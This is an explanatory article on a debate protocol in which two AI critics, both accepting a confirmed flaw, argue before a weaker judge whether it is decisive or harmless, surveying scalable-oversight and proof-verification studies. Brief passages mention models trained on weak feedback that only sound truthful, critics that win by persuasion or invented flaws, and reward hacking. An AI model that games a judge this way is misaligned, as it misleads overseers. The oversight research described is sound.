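# Debate between AI critics over whether a confirmed flaw matters

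## What is the judge asked to decide, and why use two critics?

A debate over a confirmed flaw is a procedure for judging work that the judge cannot fully check. Two AI critics agree that a piece of work, such as a proof, a program, or a research paper, contains a particular error. One critic argues that the error ruins the work, and the other argues that it makes no real difference. The judge, a person or AI model less capable than either critic, decides which critic is right. The procedure is a variant of debate, a method that researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

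### Supervising work one cannot check

Developers train AI models partly on feedback. A person or another model scores outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the scorer can't tell good outputs from bad ones, this training produces models that merely sound truthful. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time.

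*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks. For others, such as a robot's backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise when it is done well. The hardest tasks to supervise have answers with flaws too subtle for a person to notice. An AI system could point those flaws out, but the person would still have to judge whether the criticism is sound, since it may also be flawed.

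Their proposal has two competing agents work through this regress. Each agent sees the question and states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in one setting and fail in another.

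Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Irving and colleagues use the exchange to show how one short line of argument can stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments. The exchange is also partly a dispute about significance, because both agents accept that the traveller lacks a passport but disagree about whether this rules out Bali.

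### Why one critic is not enough

In this literature, a critic is a model that looks for mistakes in someone else's work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) lists critique as an approach to supervision separate from debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though critics sometimes hallucinated problems.

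A single critic is a poor guide to how much a real flaw matters, because almost any mistake can be presented either as a sign of a deeper problem or as a slip that a competent reader would fix without comment. A judge who hears only one of these arguments has little to weigh it against. A second critic assigned to argue the opposite side has an incentive to supply whatever the first left out, such as an input that crashes the program or a two-line fix.

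The usual way to measure whether a second critic is worth adding is to compare debate with consultancy. In the version that Michael and colleagues introduced, the judge talks to a single expert who argues for one of two answers, chosen at random, and so defends the right one half the time. They doubled the expert's length limits so that the judge could read as much argument per round as in a debate, and they intended this set-up as a worst case of training on human feedback. Elasky and colleagues prefer "open" consultancy, in which a model argues for a solution it produced, because a model forced to defend an answer it would reject may argue badly and make debate look better by comparison.

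If consultancy were applied to a confirmed flaw, a coin toss would decide whether a single critic argues that the flaw is decisive or that it is harmless. It would also make sense to record the judge's opinion before the critic argues. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this for ordinary debates on factual claims, and their title gives the result: *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

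### The arrangement, step by step

1. An author, human or AI, produces a piece of work with a stated claim or purpose.
2. A critic points to one specific flaw in it.
3. The judge checks that the flaw is there. If the judge cannot confirm it, the procedure stops, and what remains is an ordinary dispute about whether the flaw exists.
4. Both critics stipulate the flaw. As opposing lawyers do with an uncontested fact, they agree on a sentence that describes it, and neither may go back on that sentence later.
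5. Whoever runs the debate assigns the sides by lot. The prosecuting critic must argue that the flaw is decisive, meaning that it leaves the claim false or unsupported or makes the work fail at its purpose. The defending critic must argue that it is harmless: real, but leaving the claim or purpose intact, perhaps after a small repair.
6. The critics argue up to a fixed length, and each may hand the judge things to check.
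7. The judge rules "decisive" or "harmless", and the critic on that side wins.

Small details of the debate procedure can affect the judge's decision. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write each round simultaneously because earlier work suggested that judges favor whoever speaks second.

Step 5 assigns each critic a side, which departs from the 2018 proposal. Irving and colleagues wanted both agents free to choose what they argued for, including the same thing, so that training would reward nobody for fooling the judge. Assigned sides remove that protection, because one critic has to argue that the flaw is fatal even when it is plainly harmless. But the judge always hears both cases, and an experimenter who knows the right answer can count how often the critic on the wrong side wins. Irving and colleagues fixed one honest and one lying player in their first experiment for much the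 same reason, since honesty is the best strategy if the honest player beats any liar. Free choice also has a drawback here. If both critics chose "harmless", the judge would have only their agreement to go on, and similar models may well share a blind spot.

### How this differs from ordinary debate between a proposer and a critic

In the format that Elasky and colleagues study, a proposer writes a solution and argues for it, a critic says whether it agrees, and the judge rules on whether the solution is correct. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a similar exchange to train models. Alice gives a solution, Bob critiques it, Alice rebuts the critique, and a judge model gives the verdict. When Bob objects to a step in Alice's solution, the judge must first work out whether anything is wrong with that step.

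Often the judge only has to decide whether a flaw is real. For example, one of the test sets that Elasky and colleagues chose consists of abstract puzzles whose answer is a grid of cells. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the hidden grid exactly, so any wrong cell makes it incorrect, and nobody needs to argue about how much that cell matters.

A mistake is less likely to invalidate a longer piece of work. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran an error-finding system on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, each offered as the solution of a central problem in its area. The system found nontrivial mistakes in all 11. Human experts confirmed that the mistakes were real, and the main conclusions still held after revision. A judge who treated "contains a real error" as "wrong" would have rejected all 11. However, 11 preprints from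 one company are too small and narrow a sample to show how often a confirmed mistake is fatal in general.

### One slip, two rulings

Suppose that x is a real number and x² = 5x. An author divides both sides by x and gets x = 5, forgetting that the division is valid only if x is not zero. The judge can confirm this flaw without help, because x = 0 makes both sides equal 0 and is therefore also a solution. Both critics accept the sentence "the author divided by x without treating the case x = 0".

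Now suppose the author claims that x = 5. The prosecuting critic tells the judge to try x = 0, which satisfies the equation, so the claim is false. The defending critic can reply that the author surely meant nonzero solutions, or that adding "if x is not zero" would fix the problem. But adding that condition replaces the claim with a weaker one, so the flaw is decisive.

If the author had instead claimed that x is at least 0, inferring this from x = 5, the prosecuting critic could truthfully say that the derivation as written covers only nonzero x. The defending critic could reply that x = 0 also satisfies the claim. It could also avoid the division by rewriting the equation as x(x − 5) = 0, which gives x = 0 or x = 5, neither of them negative. More simply, it could point out that 5x equals x², which is never negative, so x is not negative either. The judge can check any of these arguments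 in a few seconds and see that the flaw is harmless.

In both cases the judge saw the same slip, described in the same stipulated sentence. The ruling depends on what the author set out to establish, so inspecting the division by x more closely can't settle it. Nie and colleagues make a similar observation about whole fields of work, that an error acceptable in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in production. The prosecuting critic's complaint in the second case still has some merit, because a teacher who had set the derivation as an exercise in complete reasoning would take marks off for the slip. So the judge needs the claim or purpose in writing before the argument starts, along with some rule about how much repair a flaw can need and still count as harmless.

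A judge who can do school algebra does not need critics for this example. Critics become useful when the counterexample or the repair is hard to find but easy to check.

### What stipulation gains and what it leaves open

Stipulating that the flaw exists spares the judge from deciding whether a critic invented it, which is a real burden in ordinary debate. Nie and colleagues gave their system a separate label for errors that turn out not to exist, because a model told to search widely for mistakes will also report imaginary ones. Elasky and colleagues found that some weak judges check less once a critic has spoken, and treat the critic's disagreement as evidence. Stipulation removes this problem for the question of whether the flaw exists, provided that the judge did the checking in step 3 and did not just defer to two critics who happened to agree. It also prevents the defending critic from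 simply denying the flaw, which would be its easiest argument.

The wording of the stipulated sentence can still bias the argument. "The author omitted a case" and "the author performed an illegal division" can describe the same line of algebra, but the second sounds worse. A ruling of "harmless" covers only the flaw under debate. The work may contain another flaw that nobody has raised, and one decisive flaw is enough to invalidate it.

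The largest open question is whether the flaw matters, and stipulating that the flaw is real may remove less of the difficulty than it seems to. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow their disagreement to a single inference that the judge can check without reading the rest of the proof. Suppose the inference fails and both agents admit it. Whether the main theorem also fails depends on how the lemma is used in later pages, which the judge has skipped, and on whether a weaker lemma would be enough there.

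### The nearest existing designs

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study of this exact arrangement, in which the judge has confirmed a flaw, both critics must accept it, and they are assigned opposite sides on whether it matters, though several designs are similar.

Some work separates whether a flaw is real from whether it matters, but without a debate. In the system of Nie and colleagues, a validator first checks whether a proposed error is real and only then whether it is minor or substantial. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, a model acting as meta-reviewer does the same with flaws that reviewers raise in a paper. A valid flaw counts as critical if fixing it takes new experiments, revised proofs or changes to the core claims, and as minor if editing the text is enough. A mistake could be critical by that standard even if the paper's conclusion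 survives the revised proof, so the standard does not quite match the question the judge must answer here.

Other designs also have two opposing sides, but let them dispute whether the flaw exists. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a critic and a defender argue before a judge about how risky a model's response is, and the defender may dispute both whether a violation occurred and how serious it is. In *Let the Trial Begin* (2025), Widyasari, Ang and colleagues built a mock court for security flaws in code. An agent playing the code's author must either refute each charge or admit the flaw and propose a mitigation, and a review board decides validity and severity in a single ruling. The agent's instructions don't let it admit a flaw and argue that the flaw doesn't matter, which is the defending critic's only task.

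The closest design, proposed in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), deliberately keeps the seriousness of a defect out of the debate. An Examiner first compiles a factual record of a piece of software without scoring it. An Advocate and a Challenger then argue from that record before an Adjudicator. If the Adjudicator verifies a critical resource leak, for example, a fixed rule caps the software's robustness score at 2 out of 5, whatever the Advocate argues. Wahi's reason is that AI judges tend to be lenient, and that this leniency does harm when they decide whether a defect is serious enough to matter. Wahi has not tested the design and makes no claims about its performance. A fixed rule protects a weak judge from a persuasive critic, but it cannot distinguish between the two claims about x² = 5x. A rule that fails every derivation with an unguarded division would be right about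 "x = 5" and wrong about "x is at least 0".

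## What makes a flaw decisive, and is that harder to judge than whether it exists?

To decide how much a flaw matters, a judge has to compare the work with a corrected version. The judge asks whether the stated claim would still stand after the correction or, for a program or a medical note, whether the corrected version would do its job better. The flaw's significance is the difference that correcting it makes to the claim or purpose, so other differences, such as in elegance, do not count.

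For an argument, "decisive" can be defined more exactly. A repair is a version of the argument that removes the confirmed flaw, has no new errors and still reaches the same claim. The flaw is harmless if at least one repair takes no more than an agreed amount of extra work, and decisive if none does. A limit of zero would make a misprint decisive, while having no limit would make any flaw in an argument for a provable claim harmless, since the author could discard the argument and write a correct one. The repair must also keep the claim as stated, so adding "if x is not zero" would not repair an argument that x² = 5x implies x = 5.

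A flaw that is easy to fix is easier to excuse in an argument than in something already in use. A reader who notices a missing case in a proof can fill it in and read on. But a program that crashes on a common input has failed its users even if the fix is one line, and a medical note that omits an allergy may mislead the next doctor before anyone corrects it. The judge therefore needs to know whether to rule on the work as it stands or after repair.

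### False, unsupported or easily repaired

A broken step shows that the argument, as written, does not establish its conclusion. The conclusion may be false, it may be true but unsupported, or a few extra lines may fix the argument. A prosecuting critic can gain by blurring these possibilities, since "the proof fails" is easily mistaken for "the theorem is false". If there is no easy repair, the flaw is decisive whether the conclusion is false or only unsupported, but the consequences differ. Anyone relying on a false result has to stop, whereas an unsupported result may only need a new proof or another experiment.

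*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test set of university-level mathematics, reproduces an AI-written proof meant to show that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The proof shows that a shortest curve, if there is one, must bend equally everywhere and so must be a circle. It then concludes that the circle is the shortest curve, without showing that a shortest curve exists. The conclusion is true, but the expert who reviewed the proof marked this omission as a fatal error.

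The same reasoning goes wrong when applied to whole numbers. If there were a largest positive whole number, it would have to be 1, because squaring any other gives a larger number. But it does not follow that 1 is the largest. The theorem about circles is true, but this proof gives no reason to believe it.

An earlier step of the same proof contains a milder mistake. The proof defines an arrow pointing to the right of the curve and then uses a formula meant for an arrow pointing left. Changing a sign fixes this without affecting the rest of the argument.

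A defending critic could defend even the fatal step by pointing out that mathematicians proved long ago that a shortest curve exists, so a one-line citation would close the gap. The prosecuting critic could answer that the citation would supply a large part of what the exercise required. Both statements would be true, but the critics would still disagree about how much an author may take from elsewhere, which the theorem's wording does not settle.

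In experimental work, correcting a flaw may produce results that nobody can predict. *PRISM* reproduces a reviewer's complaint that three random seeds (three repeats of a training run) are too few for statistical confidence. The complaint does not show that the reviewed paper's method is worse than its rivals. Finding out would require more runs, and neither critic knows how they would turn out.

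Flaws that are minor individually can also be decisive together. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that fixing many minor errors in an AI-written proof does not help if the proof has no sound core. In the same paper, half of the 200 proofs written by the model DeepSeek-V3 contained comments with words such as "skip" or "omit". The best models tended to leave out only details, while some others left out nearly the whole proof, so calling a flaw a "gap" or an "omitted step" does not establish how serious it is.

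### Where graders draw the line

Kong and colleagues needed a rule that their expert annotators could apply to hundreds of proofs. They call an error fatal if it breaks the overall chain of reasoning or stops the proof from establishing its conclusion. Their examples include proving only one direction of an equivalence and treating a necessary condition as sufficient. An error is recoverable if a minor correction or added justification would fix it without changing the proof's main strategy. "Same strategy" is a clearer limit on repairs than "small", but people could still disagree about what counts as a change of strategy. The rule does not separate false conclusions from unsupported ones. Most of the problems ask for a proof of something true, so a fatal error usually leaves a true conclusion unsupported.

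The annotators had to read the whole proof. Some earlier datasets recorded only the first error, but Kong and colleagues rejected that approach because AI-written proofs often contain minor slips before a more serious failure. In the proof about circles, an annotator who stopped at the first error would have recorded the wrong sign in step 5 and missed the unproved existence claim in step 9. In a debate, a correct ruling that the sign error is harmless would therefore not show that the proof is valid.

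Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, distinguish decisive flaws from lesser ones differently. In their system, a model writes a solution to an olympiad problem, a verifier lists the flaws it finds, and the model revises. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The verifier must classify each flaw as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the logical chain through a fallacy or a factual mistake, such as 2 + 3 = 6. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be right but whose argument is incomplete.

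When the verifier finds a critical error, it stops checking anything that depends on the error but still checks independent parts, such as other cases. When it finds a justification gap, it assumes that the step's conclusion is true and checks whether the rest follows. This check is half of the comparison needed to judge significance. If the rest does follow, whether the proof holds depends on whether someone can fill the gap. Huang and Yang say that a major gap nobody can repair invalidates the whole proof, while a minor one may just be concise writing.

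The two sets of labels do not match. Huang and Yang call an arithmetic slip critical if it breaks the chain of reasoning, but Kong and colleagues count minor algebraic mistakes as recoverable. Huang and Yang also forbid the verifier to correct the errors it finds, so the check does not reveal when a repair would take only one line. This suits a system that sends the solution back for revision anyway. But the label "critical" only shows where the argument breaks, and a judge in a debate also needs to know how hard the break is to fix.

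A fairly high numerical grade can make a decisive flaw look minor. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 AI-written proofs from 0 to 1. A score of 0.25 indicates a fundamental logical failure, and 0.9, the pass mark, indicates a sound proof with lapses in exposition. Many proofs scored 0.75. Gonzalez and colleagues describe these as well structured and plausible but containing a few subtle, fatal gaps, such as confusing two kinds of convergence.

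Outside mathematics, graders often judge an error by its effect on the reader. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), a study of AI translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, counts an error as minor if a careful translator would correct it but a reader would still get the main meaning. This standard assumes that the translation's purpose is to convey the main meaning. A scholar who wanted to use the translation as evidence about Pali grammar might need a different standard. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) has three AI judges first decide whether a translation contains an error and only then grade its severity. An error counts as major only if at least two judges say so.

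### What AI verifiers get wrong

Huang and Yang's experience suggests that AI verifiers are better at finding flaws than at judging how serious they are. They report that their verifier seldom misses a critical error. The errors it labels critical are not always critical, but they almost always need some revision. It also flags gaps that a mathematician would not consider gaps. These are impressions from long use, and Huang and Yang give no figures.

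Kong and colleagues do give figures. One part of their test set, VerifierBench, consists of 888 AI-written proofs that experts with PhD-level training annotated. Eleven models had to say whether each proof was valid and explain why. A "rough" score marks only the verdict. A "meta-verification" score also marks the explanation. To produce it, another model compares the verifier's list of errors with the experts' annotations and deducts marks for missing the fatal error or inventing others. Here are the percentage scores for five of the models:

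| Model | Valid proofs accepted (rough) | Invalid proofs rejected (rough) | Invalid proofs rejected, with explanations marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

Grading the explanations lowered the score on invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 points across all eleven models, and the combined score (the harmonic mean of the scores on valid and invalid proofs) by 9.0 points. So models often reject an invalid proof for a wrong or incomplete reason. The best combined score was 65.1, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

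The meta-verification score mostly measures whether models find the right errors and explain them correctly, so this drop does not show that models can tell that something is wrong but not whether it matters. A verifier does not have to say which of the errors it lists is fatal, so one that lists the fatal error among several recoverable ones can get full marks. A proof also counts as valid only if the experts found no errors, fatal or recoverable. If a proof's only flaw is a wrong sign, a verifier that accepts it gets no credit.

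The valid proofs that models rejected bear more directly on whether a flaw matters. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. The model treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and unimportant choices of notation as substantive errors. A prosecuting critic with the same habit could object to almost any proof. But the experts had found no flaws in those proofs, so the model was partly inventing flaws and partly exaggerating trivial details, and the count does not separate the two. The same model also accepted 112 invalid proofs. A weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs and accepted 251 invalid ones, so its main problem was failing to notice or object to errors.

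A model can be good at mathematics and still judge minor issues badly. Kong and colleagues tested eleven models on 31 doctoral-level problems, comparing how well they wrote proofs with how well they verified 91 proofs. Better provers tended to reject more of the invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but also to accept fewer of the valid ones (correlation −0.49). GPT-5.5-xhigh, the best prover, accepted only 53% of the valid proofs. Claude-Opus-4.8, the third-best, accepted 96%, so better provers are not always stricter. The sample is large enough to show a tendency but too small to establish a rule, and developers have since released stronger models.

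Gonzalez and colleagues found errors in both directions too. GPT-5.2 Pro, which they call their strongest evaluator, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed. But in complex analysis, some models graded more harshly than the experts, because they required explicit steps in standard calculations where the experts accepted implicit ones. Whether an unstated step is a flaw depends on the proof's intended reader, and the models seem to have graded for a different reader than the experts did.

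A judge ought to be able to change the standard when the purpose changes. Gonzalez and colleagues tested something like this by giving GPT-5.2 Pro two marking schemes. The first accepted whatever a specialist would take for granted, while the second penalised advanced theorems used without derivation, as a teacher of a particular course might. The correlation between the model's grades and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model largely overrides the instructions with its own idea of rigour. If so, writing down the purpose before a debate, as this procedure requires, may affect an AI judge less than one would hope. However, the experts graded under only the first scheme, so nobody knows how far the model's grades should have moved under the second.

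### How well severity ratings agree

A more direct way to study significance is to give people or models a flaw and ask how bad it is. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, did this for notes that AI software drafts from medical consultations. They graded each fact in a consultation as critical, supporting or peripheral, depending on how much it would matter if the note left it out. Two models grading without written criteria hardly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). With a written rubric, two models reached 0.66. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes, because the second test used a different pair of models and different facts.

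One author, a physician, then graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades. Fourteen grades matched, and the other six were one step away. An outside clinician used the same rubric on 12 findings from a related study, matching on nine and differing by one step on three. Fox and colleagues take this as a sign that the rubric gives similar results with different graders. The result is less reassuring for a yes-or-no ruling, because on a three-grade scale a one-step difference can separate "critical" from "not critical".

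The same physician also reviewed ten facts that the detection system had flagged as both critical and missing from a note. Working blind, the physician agreed that only one was critical. In a second, unblinded review, the physician rated six as critical and all ten as clinically relevant. Fox and colleagues attribute half the original disagreement to context that the quick first pass had not weighed. But the physician could also have moved towards the system's grades after seeing them. The same ambiguity is a problem for debate, because a judge who changes their mind after hearing a critic may have learned something or simply deferred.

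The physician and the system agreed much more on whether something was missing at all. Fox and colleagues chose ten notes on which the system and the best of their simpler AI judges had reached opposite conclusions, and the physician sided with the system on all ten. This evidence comes closest to comparing judgements of whether a flaw exists with judgements of whether it matters, and it favours the view that significance is harder to judge. But it rests on two different sets of ten, and the physician had helped to design the study.

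In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 25 students to rate Chinese captions for eight pictures on a scale from 0 to 100. Each caption got one detail wrong: the person's age or gender, or the colour or type of a garment. The students gave the lowest ratings to captions with the wrong gender, followed by those with the wrong colour. Most models' ratings agreed with the students' about gender, but GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models rated a wrong colour as about as mild as a wrong age. Overall, the models' ratings still tracked the students' fairly well. DeepSeek-V3's ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the students' when both the model and the students saw only text.

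The students did not know that the captions contained errors, and they rated only overall quality, so a high rating could mean that a student noticed an error and thought it trivial or simply missed it. Human raters also differed between studies. An earlier experiment by van Miltenburg and colleagues with the same kinds of error had put colour ahead of gender. Part of the difficulty may be that Sun and colleagues did not tell their raters what the captions were for. The wrong shirt colour hardly matters in a caption that says which sport someone is playing, but it ruins a caption meant to help find that person in a crowd.

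PRISM's figures for AI peer review at first seem to show clearly that it is easier to judge whether a flaw exists than how much it matters. Fifteen senior researchers rechecked a judge model's labels for 25 machine-learning papers. The researchers and the model agreed 78.2% of the time on whether a flaw was valid, with an F1 score of 0.88. (F1 combines the share of flaws labelled valid that are valid with the share of valid flaws that get the label.) On whether a flaw was critical or minor, Cohen's kappa was only 0.33.

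These numbers are on different scales. If two raters each call 80% of flaws valid at random, they will agree 68% of the time and reach an F1 of 0.80, but their kappa will be zero. An F1 of 0.88 is therefore less impressive than it looks when most of the flaws are valid. *PRISM* also reports that the severity labels always agreed to within one grade, but any two labels do that when there are only two grades.

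PRISM also measures whether reviewers put critical flaws before minor ones, and humans and AI systems all scored about 0.97 out of 1. This too is weak evidence that they can judge severity, because PRISM's formula gives high scores even to poor orderings. A review that raises two critical and three minor flaws would score 0.82 if it listed both critical flaws last, and about 0.90 on average if it listed the flaws in random order.

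Human reviews raised more critical flaws in papers that the conferences rejected than in papers they accepted, while the AI reviews mostly showed no such difference. This is weak evidence that human reviewers have a better sense of what matters, because the conferences had those human reviews when they made their decisions, so some connection was bound to appear. Finding the flaws was also hard. Human reviews contained on average 31% of the critical flaws that PRISM collected from human and AI reviews together, and the most thorough AI reviewer found 64%.

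### Which question is harder?

None of these studies had the same judges assess both the existence and the significance of the same flaws on a common measure, so they do not show that significance is generally harder to judge.

There is some reason to expect that, in a long argument, judging whether a flaw is decisive is harder than judging whether it exists. As with Lemma 23.8 in the imagined proof, a judge may confirm a flaw without having read the pages that determine whether it matters. The judge must also consider possible repairs. One working repair shows that the flaw is harmless if the repair takes little enough work, but one failed repair is very weak evidence that the flaw is decisive, because another might work.

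When a flaw is an omission, finding it can be harder than judging whether it matters. Fox and colleagues tested eight simple AI judges on pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one flaw. When the flaw was an added or altered statement, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the flaw was a missing fact, the figure was 50% to 63%, where chance would give 50%. One of the missing facts was an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. A reader can easily overlook that omission in a fluent note, but its importance is obvious once someone points it out.

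For the debate over a confirmed flaw, we need to know how often a weak judge misjudges the significance of a flaw it already knows is real. An experimenter could use the annotations in VerifierBench to help measure this, by showing a judge one annotated step, explaining the error and asking only whether it is fatal or recoverable. The experimenter would have to choose the examples carefully, though, because Kong and colleagues' annotators recorded recoverable errors only up to the first fatal one. In any proof with both kinds, the last recorded error is therefore the fatal one, and a judge could score well on those proofs by learning that later errors are worse, without understanding any of the mathematics.

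## How can arguing both sides give the judge something to check?

A judge who has confirmed a flaw still has to decide whether it matters. If the critics offer only arguments, the judge may side with the more persuasive one. A critic can also supply a certificate, which is something the judge can check without trusting the critic, such as a repaired proof, an input that makes a program fail, or a calculation the judge can rerun.

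### Why a critic would supply a certificate

Computer scientists use certificates so that they don't have to trust software. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes programs that return a certificate, or "witness", with each answer so that a simple checking program can confirm the answer. For example, suppose a program gives 21 as the largest whole number that divides both 1071 and 462. The user can check that 21 divides both, but that doesn't rule out a larger divisor, so the program also supplies the equation 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071 = 21. Any number that divides both 462 and 1071 must divide the left side, and therefore 21, so it cannot be larger than 21. The user can check this without knowing how the program found the equation.

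*A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) repeats two requirements from earlier work. It should be easy to see why a correct certificate proves the answer, and easy to check that the certificate is correct. A weak judge needs both, because a long computer-checked proof is of little use to a judge who cannot tell what it proves.

A defending critic that has found a two-line repair has a strong reason to show it, because the judge can check the repair regardless of what the prosecuting critic says. The prosecuting critic has the same reason to show a counterexample. This assumes that the judge does the checking, but Elasky and colleagues found judges that only restated a debater's claims and treated that as verification.

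A narrow question also helps the judge. Nie and colleagues had the model gpt-oss-120b judge research-level proofs, either as whole solutions or one proposed error at a time. They measured how well its scores separated valid from invalid work, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for single proposed errors.

Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, argue that a model grading a proof cannot tell how serious a gap is, because it may not know how to solve the problem. Their system for olympiad problems therefore turns the gap into a self-contained statement that would help complete the proof if true, and also writes the statement's negation. Separate copies of the solver, which never see the original proof, try to prove each one. If only one attempt gets a high enough grade, the system records that result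 as proved. Otherwise it records the question as ambiguous.

With the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55% on 30 hard problems. A version without this step scored 34.3%, even with a generous computing budget. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the negations. The solvers also do not debate, and an AI model grades their proofs, so the results are not something a weak judge could check alone. But the method shows how to turn the question of whether a gap is serious into a statement that someone can try both to prove and to disprove.

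### Why it is harder to show that no repair exists

The defending critic can win by presenting one repair that works, but the prosecuting critic usually cannot rule out every possible repair one by one.

A counterexample to the claim itself avoids this problem, because no repair to the argument can make a false claim true. If the counterexample only refutes one step, the claim may still be true. Suppose an author claims that n³ − n is divisible by 3 for every positive whole number n. The author rewrites it as n(n² − 1) and says that n² − 1 is always divisible by 3. The prosecuting critic tries n = 3, which gives 8, so the step is false. But the defending critic can write n³ − n as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). One of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 3, so the claim holds and the flaw is harmless. If the author had claimed divisibility by 12, the prosecuting critic could have refuted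 the claim itself with n = 2, which gives 6.

When the claim is true, or nobody knows whether it is, the prosecuting critic may have little to offer except failed attempts at repair, which can be misleading. The developers of *ExVerus* (2026), a system that repairs proofs that programs work correctly, tested it on 187 broken proofs, each known to be fixable by changing one condition. With one attempt per proof, the system fixed 106. A prosecuting critic who cited any of the 81 failures as evidence that the proof was beyond repair would have been wrong. More attempts or a stronger model would make failure more informative, but repeated failure can also mean that a model is stuck on a bad idea. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for open mathematical problems that often kept patching one issue without getting closer to a full proof.

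The prosecuting critic can do better by showing how much is missing. One of ProofCouncil's proofs, which expert referees rejected, relied on a technical assertion that its references did not support. Schmitt and colleagues then showed the proof to GPT-5.5-Pro, which partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. After reading a human solution to the same problem, it recognised that the missing part was substantial and recommended major revisions. A prosecuting critic could present a complete proof and point to the pages that the flawed one lacks. This would be good evidence that the gap is substantial, but it would not prove it, since there might be a shorter way to fill the gap.

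Sometimes there is a checkable proof that something is impossible. To show that two networks have the same structure, you can list which point in one corresponds to which point in the other. One failed matching does not show that they differ, but if one network has a point with five links and the other has no such point, no matching can work. For harder cases, *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* gives a method for producing a list of reasoning steps that a program can check one by one. A prosecuting critic without a counterexample should look for something similar, such as a property that any repair would need but could not have.

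A judge can also demand evidence from a critic that calls a flaw small. *SnapJudge* (2026) includes a prompt for grading the severity of flaws in proofs. If the grader says that a careful reader could fix a gap in one line, it must write that line. With this prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's severity scores averaged 7.1 out of 10 for 17 proofs that conference reviewers had faulted, and 4.2 for 13 that reviewers had called correct. That comparison tests the prompt as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the demand for written repairs helped.

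### What critics can show for different kinds of work

| Work | Defending critic can show | Prosecuting critic can show | Judge must be able to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A repaired step, or a weaker lemma that is enough | A counterexample to the theorem, or a later step that needs the broken one | The repair or counterexample, and that it concerns the stated theorem |
| Program | A patch, or a proof that the faulty line never runs | An input that produces a wrong result | That the program should handle this input, and what the right result is |
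| Data analysis | A re-run without the error, or a limit on its effect | A re-run in which the conclusion changes | That nothing else changed between the runs |
| Plan | A revised schedule, or spare time that absorbs the error | A chain of necessary steps that misses the deadline | How long the steps take and which depend on which |

A critic can show that a proof fails as written by pointing to a later step that depends on the broken one. The proof may still be fixable, but the defending critic then has to supply the fix.

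If the critics can write their certificates in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check the reasoning. *Maestro* (2026), a system of AI agents that write such proofs, has an agent that judges counterexamples. It accepts only a computer-checked proof that the exact claim is false, or a checked example in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. The agent must work from a frozen copy of the claim, and a checked proof of an irrelevant fact does not count.

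Even then, someone has to check that the formal statement means what the author meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a formal version weaker than Erdős had intended. The formal version of another Erdős problem mistakenly required m, rather than n, to be nonzero. A weak judge could easily miss such a substitution, and the computer would still accept the proof.

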